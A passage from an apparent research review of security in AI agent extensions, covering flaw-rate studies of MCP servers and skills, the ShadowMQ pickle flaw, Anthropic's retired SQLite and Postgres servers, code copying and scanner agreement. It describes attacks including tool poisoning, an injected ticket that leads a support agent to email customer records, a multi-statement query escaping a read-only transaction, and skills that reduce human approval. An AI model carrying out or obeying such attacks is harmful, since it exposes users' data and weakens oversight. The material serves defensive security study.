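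The number of serious findings is an imperfect measure of risk. A skill that had none before the commit can't have fewer afterwards, however good the fix. An instruction to ask the user before deleting anything makes a skill safer, but neither scanner is likely to have counted its absence as a finding. Adding a list of forbidden commands might even raise the count, if a scanner mistakes the list for an instruction to run them. A leaked password and a suspicious-looking phrase also count equally if the scanner rates both as high severity.

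Increases were almost as common as decreases. Some of the increases may be real, since a developer can add a new feature in the same commit as a fix. But much of the change in both directions could come from scanners responding to different wording. To tell real changes from scanner effects, someone would have to run each skill on the same tasks before and after the commit, which Huang and colleagues recommend as a form of regression testing.

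All of this evidence comes from the most active part of an already active sample. Nobody has made the same comparison for skills with two stars and a single author. Those skills presumably have fewer security fixes, and the fixes may well be worse.

### Flaws in MCP servers

Hasan and colleagues collected 1,899 MCP servers in March 2025. They took 343 from a list that Anthropic maintained and found the other 1,556 by searching GitHub for code that uses the protocol's software kits. They then dropped every server with fewer than ten stars, to exclude what they call toy projects. The percentages in their abstract apply only to the remaining 583 servers.

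SonarQube, a general-purpose code analyser, found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of these servers. Exposed credentials were the most common, at 3.6%. Hasan and colleagues also looked for tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains text that steers the AI into harmful actions. They ran the scanner for this, mcp-scan, on a random sample of 83 servers because each one had to be installed and configured. They reported a rate of 5.5%, or four or five servers. With so few cases, the true rate among the 583 could plausibly be between about 2% and 13%.

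The same servers had good health metrics, the usual signs of an active project. They averaged 5.5 commits a week, compared with 2.5 in earlier research on ordinary software, and 42.2% used continuous integration, which builds and often tests each change automatically. A team can still add features every day without ever looking for security flaws. The ten-star rule had also removed many of the inactive projects.

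In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure. They analysed 222 servers written in Python and found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86.0%). They used CodeQL and Joern, two programs that search code for known patterns, and ran a Cisco scanner on some of the servers. They matched the results to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of programming mistakes. A weakness here is a mistake that could let an attacker in under the right conditions, and most software of any size probably contains one.

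The two studies also looked at different servers with different tools, so the rise from 7.2% in 2025 to 86.0% in 2026 does not show that quality declined. Kumar and colleagues treat whoever sends requests to the server as untrusted, which matters a great deal for servers that run on the user's own computer. Normally, only the user's agent sends requests to such a server. Many of the weaknesses are harmless if nobody else controls the agent, but an attacker who has taken control of it through prompt injection may be able to use them to gain access to files or a command line.

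*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a typical case in which a server for drawing charts passes the chart description it receives straight to eval, the Python function that ComfyUI bans in custom nodes. The server is one of 377 vulnerable ones that the study's scanner, MCPInspect, identified in a single registry.

A larger and newer census, *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), covers 21,643 servers and describes their weaknesses as "mundane" and their instability as "structural". If that is right, a competent reviewer would recognise most of the flaws, but the review would soon be out of date.

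### The projects that researchers leave out

Many researchers filter out small projects, as Hasan and colleagues did. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) found 13,555 repositories that implement an MCP server and kept 470 after applying modest requirements for stars, forks and recently closed issues. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026), by another team, excluded 1,301 of 1,774 repositories, partly by requiring at least five contributors and 100 commits.

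Both teams were studying bugs, so it made sense to filter for projects where people had reported some. But the first filtering step removes a server with one author, nine stars and no bug reports, which is the kind of extension least likely to have had a second person read its code. Such projects are common. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classes more than half of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned.

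Safeguards are also hard to study in these data because only 1.4% of the repositories covered by *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) focus on security or privacy. Average flaw rates for MCP servers therefore reflect almost entirely privileged code, and are almost no help in estimating how often a safeguard fails to stop what it should.

### Trend Micro's sweep of 19,000 repositories

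The security company Trend Micro used AI agents to search for flaws on a much larger scale and included small projects. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser describe how an agent built on Google's Gemini read the code of more than 19,000 MCP server repositories and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. They then asked the same model to discard the unproven ones, and it kept just over 15,000. They passed a random sample of 2,287 of these to a second agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. Finally, they read the 438 themselves and confirmed 93 as exploitable.

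The 4.1% is 93 divided by 2,287, a share of the reported vulnerabilities that survived the second round. Oliveira and Fiser apply it to the 19,000 repositories to get about 770. They call this total vulnerabilities in one place and repositories in another, but a rate per report can't be multiplied by a number of repositories.

Applying the rate to the roughly 15,000 reports gives about 610 exploitable vulnerabilities. The 93 confirmed ones were in 68 repositories. At that ratio, the 610 would be in about 450 repositories, or 2.3% of the total. A complete check would probably find more repositories with several flaws each, so the real number of affected repositories is probably somewhat lower.

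In other respects 2.3% is probably too low. Nobody read the 1,849 reports that the second agent rejected, and the first agent may have missed flaws that never became reports. Oliveira and Fiser also did not count a missing login check as a vulnerability, because most MCP servers lack one. They read 438 reports and set aside 56.4% as irrelevant in context, including many about flaws in local servers that an attacker could reach only by controlling the agent or the machine. They acknowledge that some of these flaws are exploitable if an attacker redirects the agent's requests to a malicious model. Kumar and colleagues would count such flaws, which explains part of the gap between 2.3% and 86.0%.

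| Study | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 skills | Malicious, careless or risky patterns | 26.1% of skills |
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 servers with at least ten stars | General vulnerabilities | 7.2% of servers |
| Hasan and colleagues | 83 of those servers | Tool poisoning | 5.5% of servers |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python servers | Catalogued weaknesses | 86.0% of servers |
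| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 AI-reported flaws | Flaws confirmed by hand as exploitable | 4.1% of reports |

The confirmed flaws were mostly of familiar kinds. About 26% were SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes a database command, and 22.5% let an attacker run code on the machine. The latter often occurred when a wrapper around a well-known command-line program put the user's text into a command without checking it.

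### Signs of AI-written code

Oliveira and Fiser also tried to find out how much of the code AI had written. GitHub's records showed activity by AI bots in 8.3% of the repositories. Since many developers publish such code under their own names, the researchers also searched for traits they associate with AI-written code, such as emoji in source files, decorative dividers and excessive error handling. On this basis, they estimate that AI helped write at least 20% of the repositories. Of the 68 repositories with confirmed vulnerabilities, 42.6% had such traits.

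This comparison is weak evidence that AI-written servers are more dangerous. The 20% is a deliberately cautious minimum, and the true share could be much higher. Larger repositories have more room for both a stray emoji and a vulnerability, so size alone could explain some of the association. The bot records also point the other way, since AI bots were active in only two of the 68 vulnerable repositories (3%). A fair test would compare repositories of similar size and apply the same threshold for AI traits to both groups.

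An author who had an AI write the code may never have read it closely. In that case, the code has not had even the first possible check, the author's own review. Emoji and bot records cannot show how often this happens.

### Popularity and verification badges

In a follow-up, TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, Trend Micro's researchers matched the AI-reported issues to 9,695 servers in four public directories. Excluding servers whose only problem was a missing login check left 2,259 with other issues. The average number of issues per server hardly varied with stars, commits or whether a directory had verified the server.

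This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The issues come from the earlier sweep, in which only about 4% of the sampled reports proved exploitable. The averages also seem to cover only servers with at least one issue, in which case they can't show whether popular servers are less likely to have any. Of the 4,982 issues, 2,054 are cases of missing login checks, which the researchers had judged too minor to count on their own.

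Liu and colleagues found flaws in 35.2% of skills from repositories with more than 100 stars and in 46.1% of the others. They suggest that community scrutiny may offer some protection, but careful developers may also attract more stars. Both rates are again above the overall average, so this comparison too must rest on a subset. Even in the more popular group, SkillScan flags more than a third of the skills, so users can't safely install them without checking.

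### Whether a second person reviews changes

None of these studies reports how many extension changes a second person approved before release, and no published figure exists for skills, MCP servers, hooks or custom nodes.

OpenSSF Scorecard (2026), an automated tool that rates a project's security practices from 0 to 10, is the nearest thing to a standard measure. Its Code-Review check concerns whether people review changes before a project accepts them. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) applies the tool to 3,248 repositories of scientific software, but nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of AI extensions.

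A project's overall Scorecard score can reveal little about code review, as one result shows. In May 2026, powertools-mcp, a company-run MCP server, scored 7.8 overall and 10 for maintenance, with 30 commits in 90 days. It scored 0 for code review because Scorecard had found only one change to assess, and nobody had approved it. One change is far too few to judge a project by, but a user who saw only the 7.8 would not have known that there was so little evidence about review.

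A survey would also have to account for missing scores. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) explains that Scorecard gives −1 when it can't assess a practice, for instance when it finds no pull requests, and 0 when the project fails the check. A developer who works alone and commits directly may therefore get −1. Dropping those projects would overstate how common review is, while counting them as failures would fault developers who have no colleague to review their code.

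Open-source projects in general had an average Code-Review score below 1 out of 10 in Sonatype's 2023 data. A year earlier, Sonatype, which sells software-security products, had found that code review was the practice most closely associated with good security. Projects with reviewers probably also have more money and more experienced staff, so review may explain only part of that association. AI extensions are newer and often have a single author, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to score higher.

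Two studies of code written by AI agents offer another rough comparison. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), 22% of accepted pull requests from agents (1,501 of 6,819) had review comments. This could understate review, because a reviewer can approve a change without commenting, though some of the comments may be trivial. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) has review records for 5.4% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 51.2% of those from GitHub's Copilot, with the other agents in between. A missing record may mean that nobody reviewed the change or that the data are incomplete. Both studies cover general software projects, which are more likely than small extensions to have a second maintainer.

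A few extension projects describe their own review procedures. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills for researchers in which automated checks cover structure and security while people review the substance of the guidance. The structural check covers only the 105 skills that contain scripts, and the library's maintainers found broken file paths in two of the others. Only 20 of the 105 test suites run when someone proposes a relevant change. The documentation is unusually candid, and the project is probably more careful than most, but a stated policy of human review doesn't show how closely anyone read a given change.

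Researchers could now measure review in MCP servers directly. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) released records of 1.6 million pull requests to server projects and 620,151 reviews. A sound estimate would start from the sample of servers for which they collected reviews, take the changes that maintainers accepted, and count those that a person other than the author had approved, leaving out bots. Dividing total reviews by total pull requests would not show how many changes were reviewed, because the reviews cover only that sample and a single pull request can have several.

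A review rate would also have to include changes that never went through a pull request. Toeppe and colleagues record these direct commits separately in their dataset, but they don't publish a review rate either. Even then, the smallest projects would be missing, because Tounoussi and colleagues gathered pull requests only from servers with at least ten stars, 13,966 out of 78,302 candidates. Learning about review depth would require reading a sample of the reviews.

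## How flaws and safeguards spread by copying

Counting the reviews in one project misses code copied from another. Developers often paste in a file that works elsewhere and assume that someone checked it there. When they don't know what the code does or whether it works in its new place, it is called cargo-cult code. For example, a hook that blocks the Linux deletion command `rm` does not block the Windows command `del`. A Windows user who copies the hook without checking it may believe their files are safe and give the agent more freedom.

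Copying can also make software safer, because a function that many people have used and tested is usually more reliable than a new one. But somebody still has to check that the original works and that it suits the software it is being copied into.

### What copied text can prove

If two files have the same comments, spelling mistakes and odd settings, they almost certainly have a common source. Some files name the source in their first line. These signs don't show whether the copier understood the code. A developer who studied every line and judged it safe on a private network would leave the same file as one who read none of it. To show that the code is cargo-cult code, meaning code copied without understanding, a researcher would need further evidence, such as a review discussion or an interview.

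A shared flaw is weaker evidence of copying than shared text, because developers who solve the same problem often make the same mistake. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 688 repositories of software for training, running and connecting AI models, and 251 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. In LLaMA-Factory, a program for training models, a user could supply the location of a malicious file, which the program loaded directly. A similar program, ms-swift, put the location into a command, which started a process that loaded the file. Both programs let the file run an attacker's code, but they used quite different code to load it.

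### ShadowMQ

Oligo Security, which sells software that detects attacks on running programs, found a flaw it named ShadowMQ in several inference servers, which are programs that run AI models and answer requests to them. These servers are much bigger projects than most extensions, but they provide an unusually clear record of a dangerous pattern spreading between codebases.

The flaw comes from combining two ordinary tools. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving an object, such as a list or a model's settings, and restoring it later. Pickled data can include instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python follows them as it loads the data, so whoever writes the data can make the receiving computer run any code. ZeroMQ is a library for sending messages between programs, and its Python version has a function, recv_pyobj, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step.

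If the connection has no login, anyone who can reach it can send a message that runs code with the server's permissions. Inspecting the message after it has loaded is too late. The same function does little harm on a closed network where every sender is trustworthy, so a developer who tests it there will see no problem.

In 2024, Oligo's researchers noticed the pattern in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. Meta fixed it that October by replacing pickle with JSON, a text format that holds data but no instructions. The researchers then checked other inference servers and found nearly identical code in five.

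One was vLLM, a popular open-source server. Its flaw was harder to exploit than Meta's. According to *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the flaw affected secondary machines that receive data from a primary one. An attacker would usually have to take over the primary machine or intercept its traffic first. The vulnerable engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and fixing it would have required extensive changes, so the maintainers decided not to. They told anyone still using that engine to keep it on a secure network.

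Oligo describes vLLM as fixed because a safe engine had become the default. The Hacker News reports more precisely that the maintainers addressed the issue without fixing it. OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source packages, lists the flaw as fixed from version 0.10.0.

SGLang, another open-source server, had the same insecure logic in a file that begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang, according to Oligo. The table shows how each project responded.

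| Project | Evidence of copying | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Earliest case Oligo found | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Similar code, no documented copying from Meta | Made a safe engine the default and left the old one unfixed |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Similar code | Added a check, in version 0.18.2, that the sender holds a secret key |
| SGLang | Header naming vLLM as the source | Incomplete fixes as of November 2025 |
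| Modular's Max Server | Logic borrowed from vLLM and SGLang | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a data-only format, in June 2025 |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | Similar code | No fix as of November 2025 |

Press coverage traced the whole family of flaws back to Meta, but the published evidence of copying covers only SGLang and Modular. Developers of the other projects may have copied the code too, or they may have found the same convenient function in the same library. Oligo also concludes that one project copied another's code "without fully understanding the implications", which is a plausible inference from the code. However, the header in SGLang shows that somebody knew where the file came from, and they may also have known about pickle's risks and assumed the network would be private.

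Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet and says some clearly belonged to working inference servers. Its search recognised them by the bytes that every ZeroMQ connection sends when it opens. Those bytes don't show whether the program behind the connection uses pickle, so the search can't establish how many servers an attacker could have taken over.

A similar flaw turned up in October 2026 in LMCache, a program that speeds up servers such as vLLM. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) traces the flaw to a version released in October 2025, a year after Meta's fix. Nobody has shown that LMCache's developers copied the code. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists versions before 0.5.6 as affected, which suggests 0.5.6 contains a fix.

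LMCache's server accepts connections only from its own machine by default. However, the project's sample configuration for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, opened the server to every network its machine was on. Someone who started from the sample would have got the dangerous setting without choosing it.

Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft all employ security engineers, and SGLang names Google Cloud, LinkedIn and xAI among its adopters. So professionals as well as hobbyists reuse code without checking it, and having large companies as users doesn't guarantee that one of them will find the flaw. The bigger projects do have an advantage after the code has been copied. Oligo chose to examine them because they were widely used, and most had people who could respond. The same few lines in a single-author MCP server might never be reported.

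### Anthropic's SQLite and Postgres servers

Anthropic published reference MCP servers for two common databases, SQLite and PostgreSQL. Each contained a flaw that let a request do more than it should, and Anthropic retired both servers without releasing a corrected package.

The SQLite server pasted text from a request straight into a database command, so the database could run part of that text as a command. The standard defence is to send the command and the text separately, and the security organisation OWASP has put this at the top of its advice for more than a decade. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes how an attacker could exploit the flaw through a customer-support form. The attacker writes a message that closes its own database entry early and adds a second ticket, already marked as open, with instructions for the AI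 support agent. If the agent is set up to treat open tickets as safe, it follows the instructions and emails customer records to the attacker.

Anthropic archived the repository on 29 May 2025, which made it read-only. By then people had forked or copied it more than 5,000 times. Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June. Anthropic replied that an archived demonstration was out of scope, and it planned no patch.

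The number of forks is not enough to support Trend Micro's inference that the code now sits inside thousands of agents, many of them probably in production. Forking a project on GitHub takes one click, and people do it to save the project or propose a change as well as to run the code. The count probably also covers the whole repository, which held other sample servers. The count does show how many separate copies a correction would have had to reach.

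Trend Micro offers owners of those copies a short patch, which also needs checking. It rejects any query that contains a semicolon, because attackers use semicolons to add a second command. It would also block the many harmless queries that end with a semicolon.

In the Postgres server, the flaw was in the safeguard itself. The server was meant to let an agent read a database without changing it, so it ran each query inside a read-only transaction, a mode in which Postgres refuses all changes until the transaction ends. But it also accepted several commands in one request. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that a request could end the transaction and then delete every table. The server would afterwards try to undo a transaction that had already ended.

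A test that sent a single deletion command would have passed, because Postgres would have rejected the command. A reviewer could find the gap only by asking what else a request could contain. Datadog's patch allows only one command per request and discards the database connection afterwards. Its researchers also recommend giving the server a database account with restricted permissions, which would stop unauthorised changes to the data even if the read-only mode failed. Restricted permissions wouldn't prevent every attack on the unpatched server, because requests shared connections. An attacker could set a one-millisecond time limit on a connection and make other people's queries fail.

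Anthropic released the server on 19 November 2024, and a researcher reported the flaw eight days later. Datadog found it independently and sent Anthropic a report with a patch on 1 April 2025. On 9 April it gave the same patch to Zed Industries, which maintained a public fork, and Zed released a corrected version that day. Anthropic added a fix to its own repository on 29 May, the day it archived the server, but did not publish a new package. In August 2025, six weeks after Anthropic deprecated the package, the flawed version still had about 21,000 weekly downloads from npm. The version on Docker Hub, a registry of ready-to-run software, had another 1,000.

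A copy can become safer than its original, as Zed's fork did. But the fork has a different name on npm, so a configuration file that names Anthropic's package still fetches the original. Users got the fix only if they heard about the fork and switched.

### The defence that it was only a sample

Anthropic had labelled these servers as reference implementations, and Trend Micro accepts that the label was clear. Sample code has to be short enough to teach from, and every extra check makes it harder to follow. Through the label, Anthropic also told users that they were responsible for making the code safe before depending on it. Even a perfect patch from Anthropic wouldn't have changed other people's forks.

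This defence is weaker because Anthropic distributed the Postgres server as a finished package, which users could install and run without opening the repository where the label was. Even allowing for automated downloads, 21,000 a week is far more than one would expect from people studying an example of a retired server.

The label is also a better excuse for a missing feature than for a protection that doesn't work. A careful reader can see that a sample has no login and add one, but the Postgres sample appeared to have the protection it needed. Since developers learn from samples by imitating them, a flaw in a sample can spread even among people who use it exactly as intended.

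On balance, the defence is reasonable for the SQLite server, which Anthropic had already retired when Trend Micro reported the flaw. It is weak for the Postgres server, because Anthropic had known about that server's flaw for six months before retiring the server and had a finished fix it could have published as a last release.

### How much people copy

Agent skills are especially easy to copy, because a skill is just a folder. For *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,797,117 skill files from public GitHub repositories in July 2026 and found only 1,877,981 distinct texts. The other 50.5% were exact duplicates. Ordinary forks can't explain this, because GitHub's search includes a fork only if it has more stars than the original.

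Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. The dataset paper *SkillCenter* (2026) describes an Anthropic skill for making presentations that appeared word for word in 41 places across 35 repositories. A copy of another Anthropic skill had one added line, an identification number, so an exact-match filter treated it and the original as unrelated.

Many of these duplicates may have no users, because some repositories exist only to collect skills. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, tried to exclude such collections, one of which held 8,187 skills. That left 23,199 skills in 5,876 projects with at least ten stars. The researchers could trace only 16.0% of these skills to an entry on skills.sh, the catalogue that shows outside audits beside its listings. Their matching would have missed heavily reworked or renamed copies, as well as copies from other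 sources. Even so, copies from a catalogue seem to be a minority of the skills in working projects.

The scripts inside skills may be more uniform than the instructions. Liu and colleagues began with 54,980 scripts and removed 34,956 that appeared in more than one skill, 12,337 standard templates and 4,113 files unrelated to the skills, which left 3,574. The same clean-up reduced the number of skills by only 27%, so many skills had their own instructions but shared a script with others. Some of that sharing is harmless, such as one author using the same helper script in several skills.

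Developers also copy the standing instructions they give to coding agents. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2025) studied rule files for Cursor, an AI code editor, in 401 repositories and found that 28.7% of the lines were duplicates. Some repositories had copied everything, and the rest averaged 16.3%. Short, common phrases will sometimes match by chance, but they also traced passages to the documentation of other software, to similar projects and to public collections of templates. The repositories averaged 7,064 stars, and organisations owned 73% of them, so this is another habit that professionals share with hobbyists.

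A few rule files still contained a chatbot's conversational reply, such as "Okay, I can help you summarize this pattern". This is about the strongest evidence text alone can give that someone pasted without reading, but the person may have read the useful part carefully and overlooked the first line.

Copying is harder to assess among MCP servers. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites earlier research that found widespread code cloning among server repositories, but its own comparison of tool descriptions found no near-duplicates between different authors. That comparison covered only the 48.8% of sampled servers that would start, although several checks gave no sign that this had filtered out clones. Both results could be right if people copy a server's code and rewrite its description. In that case, a user comparing two listings would not discover that the servers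 share a flaw.

Some of the copying no longer involves a person. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested AI agents on programming tasks, including 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the existing code was insecure. Telling them to be careful about security reduced the effect but did not remove it. An earlier study, *SoK* (2025), showed six models either vulnerable or corrected code and found no significant difference in what they then wrote. The newer experiment is closer to how people now use agents because its agents worked inside whole projects. If its result generalises, an uncorrected flaw in an extension makes further flaws more likely each time an agent adds to the code.

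Instructions that weaken supervision also spread by copying. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) found that about one in seventeen skills contains a line that reduces human approval, and that a few skills account for half the copies.

### Why correcting the original doesn't repair the copies

When a project installs a package under its published name, the package manager has a record of where the code came from and can offer a newer version. It can't do this for a file pasted into the project. Security tools that compare a project's list of packages with a vulnerability database will also miss the pasted file. For example, OSV's record of the vLLM flaw applies to the package called vllm, so a project that pasted in the vulnerable file but doesn't install that package would get no warning.

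Gao and colleagues tracked 2,462 software engineering skills that developers had copied from skills.sh into their own projects. Three quarters were almost identical to the original when copied, and 1,295 never changed afterwards. Of those 1,295, 40.2% missed at least one later update to the original.

Developers who did edit their copies weren't much better at keeping up with updates. Of the 689 edited copies whose originals had also changed, 429 (62.3%) had diverged instead of taking in the update. Across both groups, about 1,210 copies had an updated original, and only 260 of them, or roughly a fifth, closely matched it. This figure is rough because Gao and colleagues required 99% similarity for a match, so a long skill could lack a one-line security fix and still count. They also compared the texts at the time of the first update, so they would have missed anyone who caught up later.

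Most of these updates were probably not security fixes, and missing an update sometimes helps. A project with its own frozen copy is unaffected if an attacker later takes over the original and publishes a malicious version. However, the project's owner has to watch for real fixes and apply them by hand.

To do that, the owner has to know where the copy came from. The header in SGLang's file was useful because anyone who heard about the vLLM flaw could have searched for that header. People who adapt skills sometimes delete such clues. In a sample of 188 altered copies, Gao and colleagues found 33 in which the developer had changed information about the skill's origin or distribution, often by removing the licence or the author's name.

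Someone also has to check that the fix works before passing it on, because most of the security commits Huang and colleagues examined made no measurable difference in scanner results.

### Where a reviewer's hour does most good

Code that is likely to be widely copied is therefore best reviewed before it spreads. If a reviewer had found a flaw in Anthropic's presentation skill before anyone copied it, Anthropic could have corrected one file. Once there were 41 copies in 35 repositories, each repository's owner would have had to hear about the flaw, recognise the file and change it. Sample servers, project templates and scripts that recur in many skills should be among the first reviewed, and the laboratories that publish many of the samples are well placed to pay for the work.

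The number of copies is an imperfect guide to which extensions to review first, since many copies are in collections that nobody runs. A reviewer would do better to also consider signs of actual use and what the code can access. A database server with a few hundred active users probably deserves review before a writing-style skill with thousands of copies.

Reviewing originals also leaves much uncovered. In the working projects that Gao and colleagues studied, 76.0% of skills had no match on skills.sh, and many of these were presumably the developers' own work. Nor can a review of the original establish that the code is safe everywhere people might use it. Using pickle may be reasonable on a closed network, but it becomes dangerous when someone opens the connection to the internet.

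A reviewer can reduce that second problem by writing the code's assumptions into the file. The words "Adapted from vLLM" stayed at the top of SGLang's file, and a warning to use the code only between trusted machines could have been copied with them. Whoever receives such a file still has to check whether its assumptions hold. If they have only an hour, they should probably spend it finding out who can send data to the code in its new place and whether the original has changed since they copied it.

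## How well automated scanners review extensions

A scanner can review thousands of extensions in a day, while a person can review only a handful. Researchers have tested scanners mostly on agent skills. Their results suggest that scanners recognise known malware well, that scanners using a language model catch much more but raise many false alarms, and that a single flag is weak evidence that an extension is malicious. The tests did not measure whether safeguards work.

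### Four ways to examine an extension

Pattern rules are the simplest method. The scanner searches an extension's files for fixed patterns, such as a command that deletes folders. Rules run fast and take little computing power, and a maintainer can look up which rule triggered each flag. But rules don't take the code's purpose into account, and a backup tool may read every file in a folder just as a program that steals data does.

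VirusTotal provides malware reputation checks, which rely on past cases. A match is usually good evidence of malware, but these checks are little help with a sentence that tells an agent to upload the user's notes, because no antivirus company keeps a record of such sentences.

A language model can read an extension's instructions and scripts together and judge whether they fit its stated purpose. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku television devices, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram, without clear limits on who could send them. Its description didn't make this clear. ClawHub's model rated the skill suspicious, though the maintainer apparently meant no harm. Pattern rules and antivirus engines are poorly suited to finding this kind of mismatch. A model can still misjudge what it reads,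 and it can't observe what the skill does in use.

The fourth method is to run the extension in a sandbox, an isolated environment where testers can record the files it opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes. A skill made of prose does nothing by itself, so testers have to give it to an agent and record what the agent does. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try out each skill with dummy data for up to five minutes. They told it to skip anything dangerous and note why. One run covers only what the agent tries, so an uneventful run doesn't prove a skill is safe.

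Most skills contain no scripts. For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills and found scripts in 11.8% to 15.7% of those from GitHub and two catalogues, but in 44.1% of those from ClawHub. In skills without scripts, pattern rules and reputation services can check little beyond web addresses and the commands quoted in the text.

### Three scanners on ClawHub

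Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners whose results feed into ClawHub's verdicts. Across 67,453 skills, SkillSpector flagged 48.7%, VirusTotal 7.7% and the static analyser 6.6%.

The researchers defined the overlap between two scanners as the number of skills that both flagged, divided by the number that either flagged. For example, if one scanner flags 10 skills and another flags 6, with 4 skills on both lists, then 12 skills have at least one flag and the overlap is 4 out of 12, or 33%.

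The flags from any two of ClawHub's three scanners overlapped by at most 10.4%. Of the 35,600 skills with any flag, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three scanners agreed in flagging only 468 skills, or 0.69% of all skills, including those with no flags.

These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because SkillSpector flags far more skills than the other two scanners. The 10.4% overlap is between SkillSpector and the static analyser. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the static analyser flagged, but even if it had flagged all of them, the overlap would have been only 13.5% (4,434 out of 32,856). SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged.

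VirusTotal and the static analyser are a fairer comparison because they flag similar numbers of skills. They flagged 586 of the same skills, an overlap of 6.5%. Two scanners flagging at random at the same rates would have had about 344 in common. No pair of scanners scored above 0.082 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The scanners' roles changed with the verdict that ClawHub finally gave:

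| ClawHub's verdict | Number of skills | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analyser | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 32.7% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 75.3% | 12.7% | 12.0% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 6.8% | 72.8% | 12.6% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the suspicious skills and hardly any of the malicious ones, while VirusTotal did the reverse. Koc and colleagues say this is because VirusTotal checks the bundled files, where malware is usually found, while SkillSpector looks for excessive permissions and undisclosed behaviour. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why SkillSpector flagged malicious skills less often than clean ones. Part of the reason may be that the researchers counted a failed or missing scan as no flag.

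The table can't show which scanner was right. ClawHub's language model was given the scanners' results, so the malicious verdicts may match VirusTotal's flags partly because the model relied on VirusTotal's results. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs the registry, and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. Both organisations have an interest in the conclusion that the scanners complement one another. The researchers have published their data, so outsiders can check the counts and label the skills themselves.

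A SkillSpector flag on a clean skill isn't necessarily a mistake, because a flag can mean that the user should know what the skill has access to. SkillSpector gave a risk score of 100 to one clean skill that uses a login already on the computer to copy the user's meeting notes to local files. The skill does this openly, but it does handle private data.

### Five scanners and the surrounding repository

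Holzbauer and colleagues found that 3.8% to 41.9% of skills failed a scan, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. A single scanner's rate can also change greatly. In their March 2026 data, VirusTotal had flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills for which it had a result, compared with 8.0% in the May snapshot, when ClawHub had about four times as many skills. The March rate may include assessments from VirusTotal's language model as well as antivirus results.

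The researchers had results from five scanners for 27,111 skills on skills.sh. Three were the outside audits that the catalogue displays, from Gen, Snyk and Socket. The other two were Cisco's Skill Scanner and the researchers' own analyser, built on GPT-5.3. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, or 31%. Of these, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and just 33 by all five.

The researchers then checked whether flagged skills still looked suspicious in the context of the project they came from. Instructions to upload files, for example, are less alarming in the repository of a file-storage service. They took a random sample of 2,887 skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own analyser had rated as serious risks. A language model compared each skill with the project's introduction and up to three of its other files. It judged whether the skill and the project served the same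 purpose and whether the repository itself looked malicious. Only 15 skills, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

If the repository check is right, nearly all the serious flags on which two scanners agreed were false alarms about malice. But the researchers had no set of known malicious skills, so they couldn't measure how many real attacks the check would wrongly clear. A skill and its repository often have the same author, so agreement between them is weak evidence of good intent. Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 20 repositories by hand and judged all 18 that were still online to be benign. With so few cases, up to about 15% of the flagged repositories could still be malicious.

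The check costs about one US cent per skill, so a registry could afford to run it on every serious flag. It can't help with skills that authors upload directly to ClawHub, which have no surrounding GitHub project. It also looks for bad intent, so careless code from a well-meaning author would pass.

### Tests with known answers

To measure precision and recall, researchers need ground truth, meaning a set of skills whose true status they already know. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. They found 703 of the malicious skills in public registries, and two security researchers confirmed each one. They generated another 3,214 and kept only those that showed harmful behaviour in a sandbox. The last 27 came from scanners' own test files. The benign skills were among ClawHub's most downloaded. Six of the 12 scanner configurations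 they tested show the range of results:

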